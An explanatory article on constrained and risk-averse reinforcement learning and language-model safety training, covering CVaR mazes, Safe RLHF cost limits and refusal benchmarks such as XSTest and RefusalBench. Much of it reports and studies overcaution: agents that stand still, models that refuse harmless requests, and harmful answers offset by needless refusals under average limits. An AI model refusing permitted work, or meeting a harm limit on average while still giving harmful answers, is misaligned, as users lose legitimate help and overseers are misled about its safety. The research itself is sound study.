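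The short path is best on average, because the guard deducts an average of only 6.4 points per episode. But in the worst 5% of episodes, the guard deducts about 76 points on average, which leaves the agent with less than −60. An agent that never reaches the goal ends with −32, so standing still is much better than the short path when they are judged by their worst episodes. The long path is better than both, but the agent has to discover it.

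The standard training method makes this discovery very unlikely. It runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst 5%, and changes the policy to improve those. If the agent takes the long path, the episode goes well and the method discards it. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". During training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, so they all had the same low return. The worst 5% then contained no information about which actions were better.

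Greenberg and colleagues also prove that training is unlikely to escape this problem by chance. If a quarter of episodes tie for the lowest return and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) found that the standard method failed even in a simplified version of the maze.

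One remedy is to train on all episodes at first, then gradually concentrate on the worst ones. With this change and extra practice in difficult conditions, Greenberg and colleagues' agent learned the long path. Mead and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way can get stuck on the policy that is best on average, which here is the short path. Their method keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They suggest keeping the cap at least slightly above what an agent earns by doing nothing, so that episodes that go better than that still count as better in training.

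### An agent that takes neither path

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the maze to have a separate safety cost. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. The risk-averse agents have to keep their average cost over the worst 5% of episodes within a limit of 5.

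| Behaviour | Average cost, guard in 15% of episodes | Average cost, guard in 10% of episodes | Cost in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short path meets a limit on the average but not a limit on the worst episodes. The long path meets both and earns much more reward than never reaching the goal. The limit on the worst episodes therefore isn't too strict, and an agent that takes neither path has made a mistake.

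A risk-averse method called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) often produced such an agent. It learns to predict the whole range of future costs and uses a multiplier to penalise the average of the worst ones. WCSAC found the long path in 6 of 10 training runs with a guard in 15% of episodes, and in only 3 of 10 with a guard in 10%. An otherwise similar method that limited only the average cost took the short path every time.

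McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long path and therefore explores it too little. The agent here receives the exact cost of everything it does, so the overestimate comes from its predictions about a path it has hardly tried, not from wrong labels.

### Exploring with optimistic estimates

McCarthy and colleagues' method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), changes how the agent explores. It trains several cost predictors on the same experience, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions tend to differ where the agent has little experience. ORAC makes an optimistic estimate of the cost by taking the average prediction and subtracting a multiple of the spread. It estimates reward in a similar way, but adds the spread.

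Suppose two predictors put the worst-case cost of the long path at 4 and 12. The average is 8, above the limit of 5, so a cautious agent stays away. The standard deviation is 4, and in the maze ORAC subtracts twice that, which gives an estimate of 0. The agent therefore tries the path, and both predictions converge to its actual cost of 4. For the short path, an experienced agent's predictors would both give about 20, leaving nothing to subtract, so the agent continues to avoid it.

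ORAC's optimism affects only which actions the agent tries during training, and it fades to nothing by the end. The final policy still uses the ordinary risk-averse estimates. When choosing which actions to try, ORAC subtracts a margin for disagreement from the predicted cost, whereas other methods add one to guard against predictions that are too low.

ORAC found the long path in all 10 runs when 15% of episodes had a guard, and in 8 of 10 when 10% did. Across both settings, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for WCSAC. The difference is large, though each setting had only 10 runs.

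ORAC's advantage in the 15% setting is that it succeeded more often, not that it found the path sooner. McCarthy and colleagues also report that it learned faster, taking 230,000 steps on average to WCSAC's 308,000, but they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs took about 180,000 steps on average.

The researchers also helped the agents by adding a bonus of 1 point in the upper right corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments got stuck in a corner and did not explore the long path enough. In a real task, a designer may not know where the safe route is and so could not place such a bonus.

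### Robots and buildings

McCarthy and colleagues also tested both methods on two simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium: Goal, where the robot has to reach a target, and Button, where it has to press a button and some of the obstacles move. The limit was 10 in every test. The table shows how WCSAC's results changed as the limit applied to a smaller share of bad episodes. The top row shows the method that limits only the average.

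| Episodes the limit applies to | Goal: reward | Goal: cost in the worst quarter | Button: reward | Button: cost in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.1 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| Worst half | 33.8 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Worst quarter | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

As with the delivery robot, each unit of cost avoided takes away more reward as the limit tightens. In Goal, moving from the first row to the second loses about 0.07 units of reward for each unit of cost avoided in the worst quarter, and moving from the second to the third loses about 1.3. In Button, the loss rises from about 0.02 to 0.8. Rewards in Button varied by several units between runs, so these figures are rough, but both tasks show the same pattern.

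ORAC made less difference here than in the maze. In Goal, it earned slightly more reward than WCSAC, 34.2 compared with 33.8 when the limit applied to the worst half, and 32.8 compared with 32.1 for the worst quarter. In Button, it earned slightly less for the worst half but kept within the limit, with a cost of 9.6 compared with WCSAC's 11.9. For the worst quarter, it earned 11.2 compared with 10.1, but both methods exceeded the limit, ORAC with a cost of 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

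The researchers also had to tune the amount of optimism. In further tests on Button, they tried two other settings for cost and two for reward, and all four exceeded the limit on the worst half of episodes. They ran each of these settings only four times, compared with ten for the main one.

The last test was CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent controls a building's energy use for a month. The agent earns reward for drawing less electricity from the grid and incurs a safety cost when the indoor temperature is too far from the target. Power cuts happen at random, so a cautious agent should keep some energy in its battery.

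| Method | Reward | Average cost | Cost in the worst 5% (limit 720) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average only | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC recovered about 15% of the reward that WCSAC gave up, with slightly higher costs that were still within the limit. During power cuts, it also kept the temperature in the comfortable range more often than either of the other methods. Meeting the limit may require giving up the rest of the lost reward, or there may be better policies that neither method found.

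Optimistic exploration could increase accidents during training, because some of the routes it tries will be as dangerous as they looked. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration. Early in training on Goal, its policy had a lower cost than WCSAC's, but that comparison comes from separate tests of the learned policy and doesn't include the exploratory actions. Those actions harm nobody in a simulator, but a real robot trying the long path might need a person or a blocker to guard it.

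### Caution in the bound and caution in training

An agent can also become too cautious because of the mathematics that enforces its limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost, C, exceeds a limit ℓ. They allow a probability, ε, of 2%. Violations this rare give a training method few examples to learn from, so their method, Canary, works with the average cost, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite average and standard deviation, says that if μ is below ℓ,

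$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}$$

To keep the right-hand side at or below ε, the agent needs

$$\ell - \mu \ge \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For an ε of 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two would be enough. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost could be at most 80 under Canary, compared with about 129 if costs followed a bell curve.

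Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with 30 training runs on each of three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run forward without using too much energy. In PointGoal, a robot navigates around hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table compares Canary with a method that limits CVaR and with one that has no limit. The percentages show the share of episodes that exceeded the limit.

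| Task | Canary: reward | CVaR method: reward | No limit: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 81 (0.2%) | 123 (3.8%) | 1,321 (69%) |
| PointGoal | 4.0 (1.1%) | 6.4 (1.5%) | 69.0 (51%) |
| IcyLake | 0.67 (1.6%) | 0.93 (2.0%) | 1.0 (31%) |

In 82 of the 90 runs, Canary's violation rate ended below the permitted 2%. Tangri and Calliess separate two sources of this extra caution. Inequality slack is the caution built into the bound, which has to hold for the worst possible distribution of costs. Optimiser slack arises when training settles on a policy more cautious than the bound requires.

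In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended without fully meeting the bound, yet nearly all kept violations below 2%. Their safety margin therefore came entirely from inequality slack. In IcyLake, 22 of 30 runs ended inside the bound, so optimiser slack made those runs more cautious still. Better training could recover the reward lost to optimiser slack without changing the safety rule. Reducing inequality slack requires a tighter bound or more knowledge of how costs are distributed.

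The real violation rate was about a tenth of the permitted rate in EcoAnt and about four-fifths of it in IcyLake. A designer who instead permitted a higher rate, expecting the real rate to stay at 2%, would therefore need a different correction for each environment. Raising a cost limit to cancel an unknown bias presents the same difficulty.

Replacing the bound with a bell curve would be dangerous. Given the averages and standard deviations that Canary reached, a bell curve predicts violation rates of around one in a billion in EcoAnt and one in ten million in PointGoal. The real rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher in PointGoal. Some of the margin that looks excessive protected against rare episodes with very high cost.

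An agent can also earn little reward and still be unsafe. Another method that Tangri and Calliess tested on EcoAnt earned a reward of only 48, less than Canary's, and exceeded the limit in 4.8% of episodes.

### When caution costs nothing

A limit doesn't reduce reward if the best policy already meets it. At a limit of 4 or more, the delivery robot loses no reward and the multiplier is zero. Even a strict limit may reduce reward only slightly if the forbidden behaviour doesn't help with the task, as in Walker2d.

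A constrained agent sometimes gets more reward than an unconstrained one. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their method applies CVaR to individual steps instead of whole episodes. The constrained agents had a safety cost of zero in all four tasks.

| Task | Reward without a constraint | Reward with the constraint | Cost without a constraint |
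|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 | 2.58 | 150.76 |
| Circle | 60.18 | 39.19 | 206.74 |
| Goal | 21.89 | 13.56 | 45.09 |
| Push | 0.93 | 2.42 | 38.48 |

The constraint raised the reward from 0.93 to 2.42 in Push, the block-pushing task. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that constraints can guide an agent towards better behaviour. In the other tasks, the constraint reduced the reward by 35% to 89%, and the Button agent achieved very little.

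A constraint can't improve the best possible reward, because it only removes policies the agent could have chosen. The constrained agent's higher reward in Push must mean that the unconstrained agent had not found its best policy, or that chance affected the result, since each figure is an average over only ten episodes. The constraint may have helped by steering the agent away from unproductive behaviour during training. If so, better training without a constraint might have raised the reward further, and caution would then lower the achievable reward in Push by an amount this comparison does not measure.

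## Language models trained under a learned harm limit

A language model can nearly always keep its safety cost low by refusing, much as a robot can by standing still. Training therefore has to make harmful answers rare without making refusal the best response to harmless requests. The standard way to shape a chatbot's answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose which of two answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference combines helpfulness and harm, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh them. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, in which annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately and training treats harm as a constraint.

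### Separate judgements of help and harm

Safe RLHF has annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, they can mark a detailed plan as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

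The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The cost model, C, learns from both the harm comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe labels. If annotators ranked answer y_w as more harmful than answer y_l, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The label terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which comparisons alone could not do.

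If the cost model is calibrated, a score of 0 means a 50% chance that the answer is unsafe, and a score of −3 means about 5%. On test data, the cost models from three rounds of training matched the annotators' labels on 85% to 96% of answers.

The language model then trains for reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its average cost within a limit, d. The researchers set d to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, that share was 2.45%, and human raters also found the model considerably more helpful. The researchers had added new attack prompts before the second and third rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. These results don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

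### Changing the weight on harm

To see what the adjustable multiplier added, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight, ν, so that each answer earned its reward minus ν times its cost. They tried seven weights and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved the answers less than Safe RLHF did.

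In theory, a fixed weight could do just as well, because the best policy under an average limit is also a best policy for some fixed weight, which is the multiplier's final value. The advantage of Safe RLHF must therefore come from finding a suitable weight without a search or from changing the weight during training. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap, although a developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

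### How refusals can offset harmful answers

In Safe RLHF, safe answers have costs below zero, so a language model can offset the cost of an unsafe answer with safe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5, whose average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. This kind of offsetting is not possible for a robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each collision, because driving carefully afterwards subtracts nothing from the total.

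Needless refusals can offset the scores of harmful answers. Suppose a cost model gives −12 to any refusal, −1 to a harmless answer and 6 to a harmful one. A chatbot receives 100 requests, 10 of them harmful.

| Behaviour | Average cost | Limit of 0 | Limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the 10 harmful requests | −2.1 | Met | Exceeded |
| Answers everything | −0.3 | Met | Exceeded |
| Refuses 30 harmless requests, answers all 10 harmful ones | −3.6 | Met | Met |

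Lowering a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but tightening an average limit doesn't necessarily do so. A chatbot that makes both kinds of mistake meets the stricter limit, even though one that makes neither exceeds it.

In this example, refusing a harmful request lowers the total cost by 18, and refusing a harmless one lowers it by 11. Training will favour the refusals that lose the least reward for each unit of cost they remove. Because the reward model scores only helpfulness, a thorough answer to a harmful request can earn a high reward. Refusing harmless requests that the model answers poorly may therefore lose less reward for the same reduction in cost.

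Peng and colleagues found that models can meet an average harm limit and still give many harmful answers. After Safe RLHF training, Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, had an average harm score of −6.92, well within the limit of 0, but 23% of its answers still scored above 0. In another test, nearly half of a model's answers were unsafe even though it already met the average limit, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

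### A limit on every answer

Dai and colleagues began by requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter requirement. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses an average for the same reason, since the stricter version covers every possible response to every prompt. A language model usually gives some probability to any text, however small, so training can make harmful answers rare but cannot rule all of them out.

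Peng and colleagues approximate the stricter limit by penalising only the part of each answer's cost that is above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C,\,0\}\big]$$

For costs of −10 and 5, the penalty is the average of 0 and 5, or 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. An ordinary multiplier suits this penalty poorly because the theory behind it generally assumes that some policy can get strictly below the limit, and no policy can get this penalty below zero. The researchers therefore use a weight that can only rise, up to a maximum.

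| Model | Limit applies to | Average cost | Answers at or below zero | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | The average | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Each answer | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | The average | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Each answer | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The change in reward is relative to the model before safety training. With the limit on each answer, both models were safer and more helpful, as one would expect if training no longer rewards needless refusals. However, the reward doesn't measure refusals directly, and 4% to 9% of answers still broke the limit.

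A limit on each answer also makes the cost model's mistakes matter more. If a harmless answer gets a score of 2, it uses up only a little of the allowance under an average limit. A limit on each answer forbids it, and training pushes the language model towards something else, quite possibly a refusal. The limit then acts as a threshold, and setting it at zero treats allowing a harmful answer and forbidding a harmless one as equally bad.

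### A pessimistic bound and a held-out test

Even an average limit is hard to verify, because developers can measure the average only on a sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. They train the model on some of the prompts, under a stricter limit than they need, and test it on the rest. If the model fails the test, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the original model or collect more data.

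During training, the average cost has to satisfy

$$\hat{\mu}_C + K(\delta)\,\hat{\sigma}_C \le \tau$$

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the average and standard deviation of the cost in the sample, τ is the cost limit, and δ is the accepted chance of returning a model that breaks it. K is larger when δ is smaller. The final test uses a standard statistical bound on an average from m held-out answers:

$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}_C}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

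The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a δ of 10% and a large sample.

The margin is much larger in training than in the test. With the researchers' settings of 4,000 test answers and a batch of 128 training answers, K would be about 0.5, so the average in training must be half a standard deviation below the limit, compared with only about 0.02 standard deviations in the test. Training needs some extra margin because it repeatedly adjusts the model to the same data, which makes the model look safer than it is. But the researchers chose the size of the margin by trial and error, as a compromise between safety and helpfulness.

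The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, trained on the kind of preference data used for Safe RLHF, with a δ of 10%. Failures were measured over 30 runs of the procedure with the smallest model, each using 1,000 training examples. No run returned a model that broke the limit, and every model passed the test. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just enough to support the promised 10%. The runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

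In a separate test on Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers tried five cost limits, with a single training run for each method at each limit.

| Cost limit | Safe RLHF | High-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −4 and −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 and −12 | Exceeded | Met |

Safe RLHF thus failed only at the two strictest limits.

The extra caution did not appear to reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, an AI judge preferred the high-confidence Llama model's answers for helpfulness 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 57% and 29%. However, the high-confidence version also used a different method for updating the model, which may explain the gain. Measuring the margin's effect on helpfulness would require changing only K.

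### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average score from the cost model, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose half of 4,000 test answers score −10 and half score 5. The upper bound on the average is about −2.35, so the model passes with a limit of 0 even though half of its answers are unsafe. The stricter training condition would reject this mixture, because the standard deviation of 7.5 adds more than 3.7 to the average of −2.5, but the guarantee depends only on the test. *RAD*, a later method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

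The score may also misrepresent real harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the label terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Without those terms, the training does not tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If zero falls among mildly harmful answers, a model can meet the limit with 90% confidence and still be harmful, while if it falls among ordinary helpful answers, the limit will be needlessly strict. Testing on more prompts would give a more precise average score but would not reveal either error.

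The researchers also note that the guarantee, like those from other held-out data, assumes the same kinds of prompts in use as in testing.

### Naming a confidence level

A developer can also require confidence in the constraint itself, which is uncertain when a method infers it from only a few expert demonstrations. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set the required confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

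They give the example of a lane change. Let φ be the share of people who would call the manoeuvre safe. The method compares the manoeuvre with the expert demonstrations and uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, to represent what it knows about φ. For a chosen confidence q, it then uses a low estimate, φ*, such that

$$P(\phi \ge \phi^*) \ge q$$

As a simplified example, suppose every relevant demonstration counts fully as evidence that the manoeuvre is safe. The estimates would be:

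| Demonstrations | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 19 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If the car may change lanes only when the estimate is at least 0.8, a user who wants 90% confidence will block the manoeuvre after 3 demonstrations and allow it after 19. At 99% confidence, 19 demonstrations are not quite enough. The manoeuvre is equally safe in every cell, so these blocks are false alarms caused by too little data.

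The experiments show the same effect. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot had to avoid walking too far backwards. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also the reward. With the confidence fixed at 80%, the reward rose as demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 and then 300, while the violation rate ended below 20% each time. The method did less well in a pole-balancing task, where violations stayed above 30%, the most that a confidence of 70% should allow.

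These demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true constraint, and the researchers removed any run that broke it. Mistakes in human experts' demonstrations could make the learned constraint too loose, whatever the stated confidence level.

A confidence level controls only misses. A constraint that forbade everything would certainly be at least as strict as the true one, so even 100% confidence does not limit how much harmless behaviour the constraint blocks. Unlike the expected-cost rule, a confidence level does not account for the loss from a false alarm. The designer has to find that loss by watching how reward changes as data accumulate. If reward rises with more demonstrations at the same confidence, uncertainty was causing some of the lost reward. Subramanian and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations until the reward reaches a chosen target, or lowering the confidence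 if collecting more is impractical.

This check works only if the safety margin shrinks as data accumulate. In the high-confidence version of RLHF, quadrupling the number of test answers halves the test margin. But in the earlier calculation, over nine-tenths of the training margin depended on the batch size, so raising the number of test answers from 4,000 to 40,000 would lower K only from about 0.50 to 0.47. A developer could collect ten times the data, see no gain in helpfulness, and wrongly conclude that the caution had not reduced helpfulness. More data also cannot remove false alarms that come from a wrong zero point or from raters who label harmless answers as unsafe.

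### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects to the adjustable multiplier itself. Adjusting it can make training unstable, and the usual guarantee holds only for an average over the models that training passes through, not for the one the developer releases. The paper replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ, that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

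$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\max\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d,\;0\}$$

If the average rewards of any two policies differ by at most R, a policy that breaks the limit gains at most R over the best policy that stays within it. If it still scores higher after a penalty of λ times its excess cost, that excess is at most R/λ. For example, if R is 10 and λ is 1,000, the excess is at most 0.01. The paper proves a result of this kind, but in practice it uses a moderate λ and does not measure the range of rewards, so the proof does not give a specific bound for the trained model.

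The penalty still depends on the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is 0, the penalty is zero, whereas penalizing each answer separately would give an average penalty of 2.5. The paper's cost scores run from 0 to 1, which restricts how much one safe answer can offset. But with a limit of 0.5, half the answers could score 0 and half 0.9, and the average of 0.45 would still pass. The paper rejects a limit on every answer on the grounds that training would concentrate on the worst violations and become brittle.

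When the penalty weight λ varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts scored as safe. With λ fixed at 30, all of them did, but the model also gave many fewer useful answers. In theory, a large λ should barely reduce helpfulness once average harm is within the limit, because the penalty is then zero. The loss of helpfulness suggests optimiser slack, meaning that training settled well inside the limit.

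To separate the effect of the penalty from that of a new cost model, the researchers trained language models with and without the penalty, using the old and new cost models in turn, and had people judge the answers from all four combinations.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
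| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model helped more than changing the rule, and making both changes helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which resembles the data used to build the new cost model, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts.

The new cost model learns only from safe-or-unsafe labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons outweigh the labels in Safe RLHF, because five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. But the Safe RLHF formula counts both answers' labels again in every comparison, so there are always two label terms for each comparison term. Dai and colleagues had tried a plain safety classifier as the cost model and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The new model may do better mainly because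 of its 2,500 hand-picked examples, which include harmless answers with alarming words and answers to jailbreaks, but nobody trained a comparison-based model on the same examples to check.

The older cost model wrongly flagged many safe answers in these tests. It classed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while people judged at least 714 to be safe. But when Peng and colleagues used a cost model released with Safe RLHF on a different set of prompts, it classed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. A cost limit that looks reasonable on one set of prompts may therefore be far too strict on another.

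A limit on each answer is easier to apply after training, when the system can compare a few finished answers instead of controlling every possible one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* generates ten answers to a prompt, penalizes any whose harm score exceeds the limit, and returns the one that scores highest after penalties. On 80 prompts, people judged 73 of the chosen answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the Safe RLHF model generated the ten answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the language model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and harm while it produces an answer. With either method, if the limit proves too strict, the developer can loosen it without retraining.

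That does not remove the caution built into the labels. The new cost model's annotators marked an answer as unsafe if it contained anything that might help someone cause harm, whatever the user's apparent purpose. Under this rule, a correct answer to a locksmith's question about picking a lock could count as unsafe, and a cost model that matched the labels perfectly would flag it.

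## Refusal benchmarks: harmless requests that look dangerous

A refusal benchmark is a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a locksmith's question about picking a lock. Researchers give the requests to a language model and count how many it refuses. Most benchmarks also include harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

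### XSTest and OR-Bench

In 2023, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand in ten categories, including questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense, and added 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Llama 2, Meta's chatbot at the time, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%.

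OR-Bench (2024) applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts that language models generated and checked. Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, ran samples from both benchmarks on three small open models. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

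| Model | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 4% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12% | 26% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 55% | 78% |

Qwen3-4B looks less over-cautious than Qwen2.5-3B on XSTest but far more over-cautious on OR-Bench, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. The XSTest figures come from only 100 prompts of each kind, so differences of a few points could be chance.

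The same experiments show why the harmful prompts matter. When the researchers removed an internal signal that drives refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, the model refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts and none of the harmful ones.

### What counts as a refusal

Refusals are hard to count because many answers fall between help and refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench in sorting responses into direct answers, direct refusals, and indirect refusals, which suggest something else without answering the question. It counts both kinds of refusal. An AI model sorted the responses. A second model failed to judge some of the 270 responses for safety reasons, but agreed with the first model on 95.2% of the rest.

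A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on whether partial answers count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts and recorded partial answers separately. On the riskiest prompts in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused directly 6% of the time. Including indirect refusals raises the figure to 17%, and adding partial answers raises it to 81%.

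AI models used as judges also make plain mistakes. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) checked its AI judge against people on 300 responses and found it right 88.7% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other 89.0% of the time. If the judge's errors were equally common in both directions, a model that really refused 14% of harmless prompts would appear to refuse 22%. Such errors also raise low refusal rates and lower high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are.

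A judge can fail much more badly. In a side experiment by Weidener and colleagues, one of three AI judges marked 58% of its assigned responses as empty or off-topic, although many contained long technical answers.

Not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe. The refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore doesn't directly give the miss rate.

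### RefusalBench

RefusalBench covers protein design, in which researchers use software to invent or alter proteins, often for new medicines. It has 47 tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target protein. One task asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that US law controls in the dual-use version. "Dual-use" work could serve medicine or do harm.

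In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave every prompt to each model five times. They also wrote 15 control prompts that ask for practical help with making something more harmful and mention no medical or protective purpose. They argue that a well-calibrated model should refuse at least 95% of these. The table shows nine of the 19 models, with direct and indirect refusals counted together in the first three columns.

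| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
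| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Over the three main versions together, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

All but one of the models fall into three tiers by how often they refused the control prompts. The eight models in tier A refused at least 95% of the time: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and four versions of Claude. The seven in tier B refused between 9% and 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 make up tier C, and each refused one attempt out of 75. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused 89% of the time, which puts it between A and B.

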